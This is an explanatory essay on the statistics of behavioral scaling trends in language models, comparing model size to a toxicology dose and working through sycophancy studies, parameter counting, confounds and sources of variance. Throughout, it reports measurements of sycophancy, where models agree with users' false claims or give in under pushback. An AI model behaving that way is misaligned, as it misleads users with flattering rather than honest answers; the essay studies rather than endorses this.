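# How much a handful of model sizes can tell us about behavioral scaling trends

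## Model size as a dose: the background

A behavioral scaling trend is a change in how often or how strongly language models show some behavior as they get larger. To look for one, researchers usually take a model series, meaning several models of different sizes that are ideally alike in everything else, give every model the same test, and plot the results against size. Size normally means the number of parameters, which are the numbers a model adjusts during training. The plot often has very few points. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compares three sizes in each of three model families. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models to learn why small models repeat a tool call that has just failed. People then conclude from a rise or fall across three or six points that larger models show more or less of the behavior.

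Trends read from a few model sizes can conflict. Sycophancy means agreeing with or deferring to a user's stated view, even when it is false, and a well-known claim from 2022 holds that it rises with model size. Several recent series suggest that it falls. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports lower sycophancy rates in larger models. On medical questions, *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports a clear fall across the Qwen 3 family, from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, and a weaker one in Llama 3, whose 8- and 70-billion models stayed more sycophantic than Qwen models of similar size. *SyPS* (2026) measures how far social cues in a prompt shift a model's answers. The 70-billion model was the least sensitive, but models between 7 and 14 billion differed widely. Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences between models and tests, and some may be noise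 from measuring so few models.

If sycophancy did rise with size, it would be a case of inverse scaling, in which performance or behavior gets worse as models get larger. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) gathered examples through a public contest and defined the term slightly more strictly, as task performance that gets worse while the model gets better at its original training objective, predicting text.

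### The size axis

Model sizes cover too wide a range for an ordinary axis. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the models ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, a range of about two millionfold, so nearly all of them would be crowded at the left edge of such an axis. A logarithmic axis gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 billion parameters is as long as the step from 10 to 100 billion. The usual empirical reason for using one, given in *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), is that performance tends to improve with the logarithm of size. Pharmacologists also plot an effect against the dose or a function of the dose, such as its logarithm, as Farinde explains in *Dose-Response Relationships* (2025).

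On a logarithmic axis, the natural unit of change is the tenfold slope, the change in a behavior for each tenfold increase in model size. The axis also makes it easier to see when two sizes are nearly the same. Models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters are about 0.06 of a tenfold step apart, so a series gains very little range by including both.

### A dose-response study

A dose-response study gives different amounts of something to different groups and measures what happens at each amount. The National Toxicology Program's *NTP Technical Report on the Toxicology and Carcinogenesis Studies of Cumene* (2009) describes one that the US government ran on cumene, an industrial solvent. The laboratory randomly assigned female mice to four groups of 50. For two years, six hours a day and five days a week, the groups breathed air containing 0, 125, 250 or 500 parts per million of cumene. The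 control group, at zero, breathed clean air in the same kind of chamber. Each mouse had its own cage. The pathologists who made the final diagnoses did not know which dose an animal had received.

Fang, Piegorsch and Barnes (2014), in *Bayesian Benchmark Dose Analysis*, set out the lung tumor counts as a dose-response table:

| Cumene in the air (parts per million) | 0 | 125 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
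| Mice with lung tumors, out of 50 | 4 | 31 | 42 | 46 |
| Share | 8% | 62% | 84% | 92% |

Toxicologists regard four doses as normal, and a typical model series has at least that many sizes. The OECD's *Test No. 451* (2018), an international guideline for cancer studies in rodents, specifies at least three doses and a control, with at least 50 animals of each sex in every group. The design's strength comes from the number of animals in each group. If the shares in the table were the true risks and the laboratory had used only one mouse per dose, about one such study in five would contain a reversal, with a tumor in one mouse and none in another that had breathed more cumene, even though the risk rises at every step.

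### Models in place of mice

Papers on language models already use the term "dose-response", but for doses other than model size. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), the dose is steering strength, meaning how hard the experimenters push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction to change its sycophancy. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) fits a separate dose-response slope for priming at each model size, so size only labels the groups. An essay, *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, compares AI risk assessment with the regulation of toxic substances, and the dose there is people's exposure. Treating model size as the dose is a further step. The analogy is useful because toxicologists have long had to draw conclusions from three or four doses, and it makes it easy to see which of their safeguards a model series lacks.

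Model size is the dose, behavior is the response, and each training run, meaning one complete training of one model, corresponds to a mouse. Repeating a run with a different random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting values of the parameters) produces a different model of the same size, much as a second mouse at 250 parts per million is a different animal given the same dose.

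A thousand prompts to one model are a thousand measurements of one unit. Hothorn (2020), in *Claiming trend in toxicological and pharmacological dose-response studies*, makes the same distinction between measurements and units in toxicology. A tumor count has one entry per animal. In the micronucleus assay, another common test, laboratory staff score many cells from each mouse, and an analyst who pools the cells will usually underestimate the variance. Statisticians call this error pseudoreplication, which means treating many measurements of one unit as if they were many independent units. More prompts give a more precise estimate of how often one model shows a behavior, but no information about how a second training run at the same size would have behaved.

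Researchers usually train only one model at each size. Pythia, a series of openly released research models, has more repeated runs than most. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) lists ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, but only one at each of the five sizes from 1 to 12 billion, where training becomes expensive. In the terms of the cumene study, most model series have one mouse per dose. This comparison slightly understates what a model provides, because a model yields a rate over many prompts, while a mouse yields a single yes or no. How much this helps depends on how much runs of the same size differ.

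The analogy also breaks down over random assignment. Mice were assigned to breathe the cumene at random, so differences in their health or weight had no systematic connection with dose. Developers choose a model's size together with its data, later tuning and release date, and any of these other choices could produce a trend that looks like an effect of size. Some researchers try to adjust for this afterwards. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, includes model family and release date in its fitted curves as possible rival explanations. Others train the whole series themselves. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) presents case studies of models trained on one dataset with a 100-fold range of compute, which is much closer to an experiment. Random assignment still has no exact counterpart, because a model, unlike a mouse awaiting its dose,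 does not exist before it has a size. The nearest equivalent is to hold the training recipe fixed and vary only the size and the seed.

A model series also has no control group, because a model can't have zero parameters and a logarithmic axis has no zero. The smallest model has to serve as the baseline, and it may itself be unusual.

Perhaps the most serious difference lies in where the answer has to apply. Drug trials mostly interpolate: doctors will prescribe a dose somewhere inside the range the trial covered. Toxicologists often want to know about doses below the lowest one tested, and for this purpose they estimate a benchmark dose, the dose at which a fitted curve reaches a change in response chosen beforehand. Fang and colleagues measure that change as extra risk, the share of animals that develop a tumor because of the chemical among those that would have stayed free of one without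 it. In symbols it is (R(d) − R(0)) / (1 − R(0)), where R(d) is the risk at dose d. At 125 parts per million of cumene the extra risk is already (0.62 − 0.08) / 0.92, or 59%. The benchmark is usually between 1% and 10%, so the benchmark dose falls somewhere between 0 and 125, with data on both sides. Even there the assumed shape of the curve matters a great deal, and *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recounts decades of disputes in which different assumptions about low doses gave risk estimates that differed by orders of magnitude. People who ask about scaling trends usually want to know about the next model, larger than any tested so far. On that side there are no data at all. (Toxicologists do make a bold leap of their own, from mice to people, but it runs along a different axis.)

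### A line through six points

A study of six vision-language models, which take images as well as text, illustrates what the usual statistics mean. In *SycoPhantasy*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had the models rate how well 173,810 computer-generated portraits of fantasy characters matched their written descriptions. They counted a rating as sycophantic if the model gave at least 70 points out of 100 while its reasoning cited less than 30% of the described features, weighted by how distinctive they were, and did not simply repeat the description. This is a looser use of "sycophantic" than usual, since no user states a view. The last column below comes from a straight line fitted to the six models' rates of sycophantic ratings.

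| Model | Parameters (billions) | Sycophancy rate | Rate on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-VL | 0.45 | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemma-3 | 4 | 11.1% | 11.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 4.2 | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 7 | 10.5% | 8.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 8 | 8.5% | 8.0% |

A fitted line is the straight line closest to the points, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to them. A height and a slope describe the line. Here the slope is −11.5, so the rate falls by 11.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size.

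The degrees of freedom left for estimating noise are the number of data points minus the number of fitted values. Fitting a line to six points leaves four, because the line has two fitted values, its slope and intercept. With only two points, none would be left, because the line would pass exactly through both and there would be no gaps from which to estimate the noise.

A confidence interval gives a range around the fitted slope. For these six models, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 7.0 points per tenfold increase in size to a fall of 15.9. If researchers could repeat the whole study many times with fresh models, and the results scattered independently and evenly around a true straight line, about 95 in 100 of these intervals would contain the true slope. The interval extends on each side of the fitted slope by the standard error (the slope's typical error, estimated from the gaps between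 the results and the fitted line) multiplied by a factor that depends on the degrees of freedom. The factor is 1.96 with very many models, 2.78 with six, and 12.7 with three, which leave one degree of freedom. The results for three sizes must therefore lie extremely close to a straight line before the interval can exclude a slope of zero.

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a slope at least this far from zero, relative to its standard error, if size had no relation to the behavior. Shah and colleagues report p = 0.002, or two times in a thousand. This is not the probability that the trend is unreal, and it depends on the same assumptions as the interval. It also depends on the measure. When they replaced the sycophancy rate with the average mismatch between each score and the evidence cited for it, the same models on the same portraits gave p = 0.09.

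The two 7-billion-parameter models received the same dose but differ by 4.5 percentage points, while the uncertainty from the finite number of portraits is only about 0.14 points either way. Over a million ratings went into this plot, but the line is fitted to only six models, which leaves four degrees of freedom. Each model also comes from a different family, so we cannot use the line to separate the effect of size from everything else that differs between LFM2-VL and the rest. The line passes almost exactly through LFM2-VL because no other model near that size pulls it away.

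### Four questions in one sentence

Someone who concludes from these points that larger models are less sycophantic has answered four questions at once: whether there is a trend, what its direction is, what its shape is, and how far it continues. The points can be good evidence for some of these answers and poor evidence for others.

When each model family has only three sizes, failing to find a trend is weak evidence that none exists. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* reports no systematic relation between size and how readily models endorse such limitations, and infers that the patterns it found reflect training data or alignment methods that persist across sizes. Three sizes per family barely support that inference. The paper is more cautious about how easily a persona in the prompt steers the models, and leaves open that effects of size may appear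 in larger ones.

A trend can have a clear direction but an uncertain shape, as in the cumene data. The National Toxicology Program's *Target Organs and Levels of Evidence for TR-542* lists a type of nasal tumor in male rats that breathed cumene at up to 1,000 parts per million. From the control group to the highest dose, the counts were 0 of 50, 7 of 50, 18 of 49 and 10 of 50. The program's technical report correctly describes this as a positive trend, since every exposed group had more tumors than the control. But the highest dose produced fewer tumors than the dose below it. A simple comparison of those two groups gives a p-value of about 0.07, so even with some 50 rats at each dose, it is hard to tell whether the curve turns down. A similar dip across model sizes would be even harder to interpret with only one training run per size.

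People care most about how far a trend continues, but the tested sizes provide the least direct evidence about this. McKenzie and colleagues warn that even the direction of a trend in smaller models may not hold in larger ones. Extending a straight line can also produce impossible predictions. The line through the six vision-language models reaches zero at about 40 billion parameters and predicts a sycophancy rate of minus 3% at 70 billion.

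## Choosing the models and the measure

Before running any prompts, researchers choose which models to test, how to measure their size, and how to score the behavior. The slope of the trend line depends on these choices. Some only stretch or compress the plot, but others change the order of the models or turn a rise into a fall.

### What counts as size

Developers count parameters in more than one way, which complicates the seemingly obvious choice of parameter count as the measure of size. *Gemma 4 31B*, Google DeepMind's model card for all five sizes of its open Gemma 4 models, gives two figures for each of the smallest models. E2B, for example, has 2.3 billion "effective" parameters and 5.1 billion in total. Most of the difference is in embedding tables, which hold a list of numbers for the model to look up for each token (a word or piece of a word).

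The 26B A4B model is a mixture of experts. It contains 128 small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through eight of them plus one that all tokens share, so only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters are active for each token. The other four models are dense, so every token passes through the whole network.

| Gemma 4 model | Total parameters (billions) | Active or effective (billions) | MMLU Pro score |
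|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 5.1 | 2.3 | 60.0% |
| E4B | 8 | 4.5 | 69.4% |
| 12B | 11.95 | 11.95 | 77.2% |
| 26B A4B | 25.2 | 3.8 | 82.6% |
| 31B | 30.7 | 30.7 | 85.2% |

MMLU Pro is a test of academic and professional knowledge. Its scores rise at every step when plotted against total parameters. If active parameters are used instead, the 26B A4B model moves to second place and the scores run 60, 83, 69, 77, 85, which looks like a trend with a reversal. A straight line fitted to the same five scores rises 30 points per tenfold increase in total parameters, but 17 per tenfold increase in active parameters. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) mixes the two counts in its parameter column, listing E2B and E4B at their effective sizes and 26B A4B at its total. Using that column as the axis would give a slope of 21.

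Other mixtures of experts raise the same problem. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has 21 billion parameters and 3.6 billion active ones, according to *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026), so it could be placed near a dense 4-billion model or a dense 20-billion one. *UniGeM* (2026) describes an 8-billion and a 16-billion model that both activate 1.4 billion parameters, so the second is twice the size of the first by total parameters but the same size by active parameters. Total parameters are probably a better guide to how much a model can store, and active parameters to how much computation it uses on each token. Since nobody knows in advance which of these a behavior depends on, the safest short series contains only dense models.

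Even dense models have a smaller version of this problem. *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?* (2026) lists dimensions for Qwen3-0.6B that give an embedding table of 151,936 × 1,024 numbers, or 156 million, which is about a quarter of the model. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the share is about a tenth. Both models use the same table for reading and producing tokens, while the 14-billion-parameter model has a separate table for each. On a logarithmic size axis, leaving out the tables moves the smallest model left by 0.13 of a tenfold step and the other two by about 0.05.

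Researchers may have to guess the size of closed models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) compares 31 models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google has not published that model's size, so Hakim estimated it at "about 50 billion" parameters.

Training compute, the total amount of arithmetic in a training run, is a second candidate for the axis. A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of (active) parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), every model trains on about 20 tokens per active parameter, so a model with ten times the parameters trains on ten times the text and uses a hundred times the compute. The slope per tenfold increase in compute is therefore half the slope per tenfold increase in parameters. If every model trained on the same amount of text, the two slopes would be equal.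 Models can also rank differently by compute than by parameters. For example, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on twice as many tokens as a 7-billion-parameter model uses slightly more compute.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and it usefully combines the effects of size, data and training quality in one number. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) gives its usual relation to size as a power law, N<sup>−α</sup>, so each tenfold increase in parameters reduces the loss by the same proportion, but by a smaller absolute amount each time. A behavior that follows a straight line against the logarithm of size will therefore curve when plotted against loss, getting steeper toward the largest models. Losses are also comparable only if the models predict the same text in the same units, and Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 divide text into tokens differently. Finally,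 the loss describes the base model, before it is trained into an assistant, whereas most studies of sycophancy test assistants.

People who ask whether "smarter" models flatter more may want a capability score on the axis instead of model size. A model's place in the series can then depend heavily on the test. Gemma 3 27B, from the previous generation and tested without step-by-step thinking, scored 67.6% on MMLU Pro, between Gemma 4's E2B and E4B. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, it scored 20.8%, well below E2B's 37.5%. Using a capability score also risks circularity, because a behavioral test that counts wrong answers partly measures capability too.

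The right scale axis depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model with 4 billion or 31 billion parameters cares about parameter count, while a forecast of next year's models probably needs compute or loss. Researchers should choose the axis before they see the results, because each extra axis they try is another chance to find a trend by luck.

### What else changes with size

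*Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) recommends Qwen3's dense models for studying how performance changes with size. They come in six sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, fairly evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. Llama's usual sizes are 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion, with a nearly tenfold gap between the last two. They also come from separate releases. In Hakim's model list, the 8-billion model belongs to Llama 3.1 (July 2024), the 1- and 3-billion models to Llama 3.2 (September) and the newest 70-billion model to Llama 3.3 (December), so a "Llama 3 series" can easily mix three training recipes.

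Models of different sizes within one release may also differ in design. Qwen3's 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models natively accept 32,000 tokens of text, while the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models accept 128,000. The three smallest Gemma 4 models take audio as well as text and images, but the two largest don't take audio. These differences may not matter for a one-line question, but the text limit could matter a lot for a test of whether models give in during a long conversation.

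Distillation is harder to deal with. In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one (the teacher), so its behavior comes partly from a model of a different size. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA describes distilling two sizes for a trillion tokens each. The smaller, Lightning, learned from Super 3, and the larger, Super, learned from Ultra 3. Their training objectives also differed. Lightning's mostly penalized it for neglecting words that the teacher considered likely, while Super's mostly penalized it for favoring words that the teacher considered unlikely, which tends to make a model's output less varied. A difference in behavior between Lightning and Super could therefore come from their sizes, their teachers or their training objectives.

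We can't correct for this by assuming that a bigger teacher has a bigger effect. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that larger teachers do not always produce better students; in one setting, a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters gave better results than one with 8 billion. The same treatment can also affect models of different sizes differently. *ReEfBench* (2026) studied Qwen3 students with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and a teacher with 32 billion. The two smaller students copied the form of the teacher's long reasoning without its logic, and about 14 billion parameters seemed to be the threshold for doing better.

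Post-training, the tuning that follows pretraining, can change the slope. Hägele and colleagues plotted accuracy against size for three versions of the Qwen3 models: base, instruction-tuned and thinking. The thinking versions improved noticeably faster with size. Part of this difference could come from the method, because the thinking models wrote out their answers, while the researchers scored the other two versions only by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. But if tuning does multiply the effect of size, that effect has no single value for Qwen3. The name Qwen3 also isn't specific enough, because the original release had one model trained for both long and short reasoning, while the later Qwen3-2507 release, according to *ReEfBench*, replaced this with separate, specialized tuning.

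### Three generations in one series

*Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) is mainly about which neurons control behaviors such as refusal, but a short passage on scaling compares five Qwen models and concludes that resistance to sycophancy grows roughly with the logarithm of size. The measure, gap separation, is based on the scores a model gives to "No" and "Yes" as the first word of its reply to a user's claim. Higher values mean more resistance. The last column below, taken from another table in the paper, shows how many of 16 false claims each model corrected.

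| Model | Parameters (billions) | Generation | Gap separation | False claims corrected, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 | 3.5 | 2.59 | 12 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 3 | 13.09 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 3.5 | 6.42 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 2.5 | 13.72 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 | 2.5 | 19.34 | 15 |

A straight line fitted to the five gap separations rises by 19.4 for each tenfold increase in model size, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 34. This fit can't clearly separate the effect of size from that of age, though it would otherwise be decent evidence of a trend. The smallest model is from the newest generation, the two largest are from the oldest, and the correlation between generation number and the logarithm of size is −0.86.

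The two 4-billion-parameter models give an idea of how much generation matters. They differ by 6.67, more than the effect of doubling the size within Qwen3.5 (3.83) or within Qwen2.5 (5.62). One remedy is to fit a separate height for each generation and one slope shared by all of them. The slope falls only slightly, to 15.7, but fitting four values (three heights and a slope) to five points leaves one degree of freedom, and the slope's confidence interval widens to between −22 and 53. Qwen3-4B no longer helps to estimate the slope, because it is the only model from its generation.

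The direction of the trend still has some support, since resistance rises with size in both generations that have two models, but its steepness has very little. A different measurement on the same five models, of where in the network a behavior arises, jumps around as size increases, so Liu and colleagues attribute it to the training recipe. Gap separation lines up better with size, but the recipe could be affecting it just as much.

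### Scores with a threshold

In the last column of the table, the number of claims that the same five models correct jumps from 12 to 16 between 2 and 4 billion parameters and then stays almost level, while gap separation keeps climbing. A claim counts as corrected if the model's preference for "No" over "Yes" crosses a threshold, so the count misses any change that leaves the preference above that threshold. When Liu and colleagues switched off 200 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, the gap fell by 30%, but the model still corrected all 16 claims.

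A threshold can also turn a steady change into a sudden jump. Suppose four models, evenly spaced in size, have average gaps of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a prompt counts as a pass if its gap is above zero. If the gap varies across prompts along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the pass rates are 0.1%, 16%, 84% and 99.9%. Most of the increase comes between the second and third models, although the average gap rises by 2 each time. With a standard deviation of 4, the pass rates are 23%, 40%, 60% and 77%, which is almost a straight line. The sharpness of the jump therefore depends on how much the gap varies across prompts as well as on the models.

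Pass-or-fail scores are still valid. A user who states a falsehood gets either a correction or agreement, and a shift in internal scores that never changes the reply may not matter in practice. But the choice of threshold can affect the shape of a curve and even whether there is evidence of a trend, as it did for the six vision-language models discussed earlier.

Two reasonable measures of the same behavior can disagree about the direction of a trend. Liu and colleagues also had a user object after two of the models had correctly answered 30 factual questions. Qwen3.5-2B gave in on 37% of the questions and Qwen3-4B on 60%. The larger model was therefore less resistant on this test, although it was much more resistant by gap separation. The result is weak evidence about size, because there were only 30 questions and the models come from different generations, but it is a good reason to specify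 what "sycophancy" means on the vertical axis.

### Easy and hard questions

The mix of questions matters as much as the score. Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether more capable models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by being erratic. They divided each model's error into two parts. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance comes from its answers changing between attempts:

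error = bias² + variance

They define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern.

To test the effect of size, the researchers used Qwen3 models up to 32 billion parameters, with thinking switched on, and up to 100 questions from each category of MMLU, an older general-knowledge test. Each model answered every question 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. The researchers then sorted the questions into equal-sized groups by how long the 32-billion-parameter model had reasoned about them, as a proxy for difficulty. Larger models had lower error in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions, but on the hardest it stayed level or rose, though these results were quite noisy. This happened because bias shrank at a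 similar rate in all groups, while variance shrank much more slowly on hard questions.

An average over all the questions can therefore go either way. The numbers below are invented to show how.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question: bias² + variance | 0.10 + 0.10 | 0.05 + 0.02 |
| Hard question: bias² + variance | 0.60 + 0.40 | 0.20 + 0.25 |
| Error-incoherence if half the questions are hard | 42% | 52% |
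| Error-incoherence if one question in ten is hard | 46% | 40% |

Both models are the same in the last two rows, but incoherence would rise with size on the first test and fall on the second. Hard questions also affect the result disproportionately, because error-incoherence divides total variance by total error and each hard question contributes more error than an easy one.

Hägele and colleagues repeated the Qwen3 MMLU test with Gemma 3 and Llama 3. On the hardest questions, incoherence tended to rise with size in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because neither family reasons at length unless prompted to, and both sometimes gave answers that the scoring program couldn't read. The program treated these as an even spread over all the options, which affects the measures of error. The researchers also trained their own models, from 47,000 to 5 million parameters,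 to imitate a simple optimization procedure. Incoherence rose with size in these models, and because they all shared one training recipe, there were fewer other possible explanations for the rise. However, the models were very small and the task was very narrow.

In the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 tests, variance means differences between attempts by one finished model, which is separate from training-run variance.

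### Problems picked for their result

Hakim's brevity study tests the effect of the prompt. It gave 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks to 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters outperformed models with at least 70 billion, by an average of 28.4 percentage points. Hakim suspected that long responses were leading the large models away from correct answers, and retested seven models on the 115 problems with an instruction to be brief. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, the small models' accuracy fell by about 3 points, and the gap between them shrank from 44.2 to 14.8 points.

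Short answers reversed the order on two of the benchmarks. On grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), small models had led by 13.1 points, but large models led by 7.7 when answers were short. On science questions (MMLU-STEM), a 27.3-point lead for small models became a 15.9-point lead for large ones. On BoolQ, a reading-comprehension benchmark, short answers barely changed the gap. Hakim concludes that the inverse scaling arose because the standard prompt suits some model sizes better than others, and that large models already had the ability.

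Hakim chose the 115 problems because small models had done better on them, so inverse scaling on these problems is guaranteed. Some of it could be luck, because Hakim's model list contains only four models with 70 billion parameters or more, compared with 19 with up to 10 billion (although the text gives the numbers as 11 and 10). Suppose size made no difference and every model had an 80% chance of solving every problem, independently of the others. Small models would still lead by more than five points, which is Hakim's criterion, on about a third of the problems, and their average lead on those problems would be about 23 points. A gap of 28.4 points on 7.7% of the problems is therefore not strong evidence of inverse scaling. However, large models are better on most problems, so lucky wins for small models would be rarer than in this calculation.

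Selection also undermines the second experiment. If a problem made the list partly because the large models happened to do badly with its particular wording, their accuracy will rise with almost any new wording, whether or not brevity helps. This is regression to the mean, and it would also produce a small drop for the small models, which Hakim found. To separate it from a real effect of brevity, one could test a reworded prompt with no limit on length, and test the brief prompt on problems that Hakim had not selected.

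Some evidence suggests that the effect isn't all luck. Under Hakim's stated rule, models between 10 and 70 billion parameters weren't used to choose the problems, yet Qwen2.5-32B, which is in that range, solved only about 40% of them. If the effect were all luck, that model should have done about as well as usual. So something in these problems may well make them harder for larger models, but the size of the effect and its cause are still unknown.

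The two reversals are the weakest part. They rest on 13 mathematics problems and 11 science problems, and with 13 problems, a single one is worth 7.7 percentage points. All four models with 70 billion parameters or more are Llamas, so the original selection could not separate the effect of size from that of model family. For the brevity test, Hakim's group of large models included two, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, that are too small to meet the study's own definition of large. The study also limited every answer to 512 tokens, and the scoring program marked an answer wrong if it could not find a final choice. The large models' typical answer was about 200 tokens, so most would have fitted, but any that ran over would look like failures of reasoning, and brevity would appear to fix them.

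The general concern behind the study is sound, because the same prompt can affect large and small models differently. When told to be brief, large models shortened their answers by 60% and small models by 15%.

### Checks before plotting

Most of these problems are cheap to find before anyone draws a line.

1. List every model's exact release, its total and active parameters, the number of training tokens, any teacher, and the kind of post-training. If the developer hasn't published one of these, leave the cell blank instead of guessing, and treat it as a possible rival explanation for the trend.
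2. Count how many sizes there are within each generation. A generation with only one size can't help to separate size from recipe. Two generations with three sizes each are more useful than six models that all have different recipes.
3. Write down the axis, the main score and the scoring rule before running the test. Afterwards, fit the line again with a second axis and report both slopes.
4. Read some raw answers from the smallest and the largest model. For each size, record the average length, the share that hit the token limit and the share that the scoring program could not read. With thinking switched off, Google DeepMind notes, the larger Gemma 4 models still produce an empty thinking section while E2B and E4B do not, so a program written for one size may misread another.
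5. Look for scores near 0% or 100%. A level line there may only mean that the test is too hard or too easy, and a continuous score may still show movement.
6. Group the questions by difficulty, using human ratings or a model outside the series, and plot each group separately before averaging.
7. If some subset of the prompts looks interesting, find it with half of the models or with one wording, and test it on the other half or with a new wording.

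## How much noise belongs to each point

Each point on a scaling plot is an estimate that would change if the researchers repeated their work. How much it would change depends on whether they drew new prompts, reworded the old ones, sampled new answers from the same model, or trained another model of the same size. Published error bars often account only for the choice of prompts.

### Prompts, wording and decoding

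A test contains a sample of the prompts that researchers could have used. If a model shows a behavior on a share p of n independently drawn prompts, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a share of 50% on 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points.

This formula leaves out the effect of wording, because the prompts in a test often share one template. *The language of prompting* (2023) found that rewording could shift performance by more than five points, even on tasks the models had seen in training. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes three implementations of the MMLU test that gave widely different scores and ranked models differently. A rewording that changes the ranking can change the trend, although one that raises every model's score equally does not affect the slope.

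Details in the prompt also affect the result. In one test in *Not Just RLHF* (2026), the prompt includes a claim that a jury of other models favors a wrong answer. The tested model gave in on 75.75% of the 400 questions, then on 78% and 79.5% when the researchers redrew the wrong answers twice. The paper calls this variation between "seeds", but the seed here determined the wrong answers, and the researchers did not retrain the model. A table of results over several seeds may therefore not measure variance between training runs at all.

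Decoding, the step in which a model picks each token of its answer, is usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) gave the same model the same 440 unsafe requests five times at a temperature of 0.7. The scores differed enough that a lucky or unlucky round could have changed a researcher's interpretation. A temperature of zero removes most of this noise but may also change the model's behavior. Averaging several answers per prompt reduces the noise without changing the temperature. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that researchers who collect only one answer per prompt can mistake decoding noise for an effect of the prompt.

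### What counts as one unit

Extra answers to the same prompt make it easy to commit pseudoreplication, which is counting related observations as independent ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which studies models that misbehave broadly after training on narrow harmful data, avoids this by treating the prompt as the unit of analysis. One of its sets of judged answers has 670 rows but only 52 distinct prompts. For another measurement, counting every row as independent would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

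The right unit of analysis is the prompt for a claim about one model, and the model for a claim about size. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that results from repeated prompting generalize to the model that gave the answers, but not to language models in general.

With one training run at each size, the error of a point has two parts:

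total variance = training-run variance + prompt variance / number of prompts

For a yes-or-no behavior that occurs at rate p, the prompt variance is p(1 − p). Adding prompts reduces the noise from sampling prompts but not the variation between runs. The table assumes a rate of 50% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs. In the last column, each of the three runs uses its own set of prompts.

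| Prompts per run | Error from prompts alone | Total error, one run | Total error, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

The squares of the errors add, so with 1,000 prompts the total error is √(3² + 1.6²) = 3.4 points. Using 10,000 prompts reduces it only to 3.0, and adding more can't bring it lower. Three runs with 100 prompts each give as good an estimate as one run with 1,000.

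Ignoring variation between training runs makes chance differences look like effects of size. Suppose two models of different sizes each answer 1,000 prompts, and size has no effect. A researcher who counts only the noise from the prompts would expect a gap of more than 4.4 points only one time in twenty. With variation between runs included, the one-in-twenty threshold is 9.4 points, and a gap of 6 points or more would occur about one time in five.

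If wording matters, the formula needs a third term, the variance between templates divided by the number of templates. Adding prompts in the same template doesn't reduce this term. If all the models answer the same prompts, some of the prompt error cancels when we compare them, because a prompt that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the others. Training-run error doesn't cancel, because each model comes from its own run.

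### Repeated pretraining runs

The example assumes 3 points of noise, but measuring the real figure requires training the same model several times. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters each on the same data in the same order, changing only the parameters' starting values. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.2 points on HellaSwag, a large test of common sense, to about 2 points on COPA, which has only 100 questions. A few changed answers can noticeably move the score on such a short test, so some of COPA's spread would disappear with more questions.

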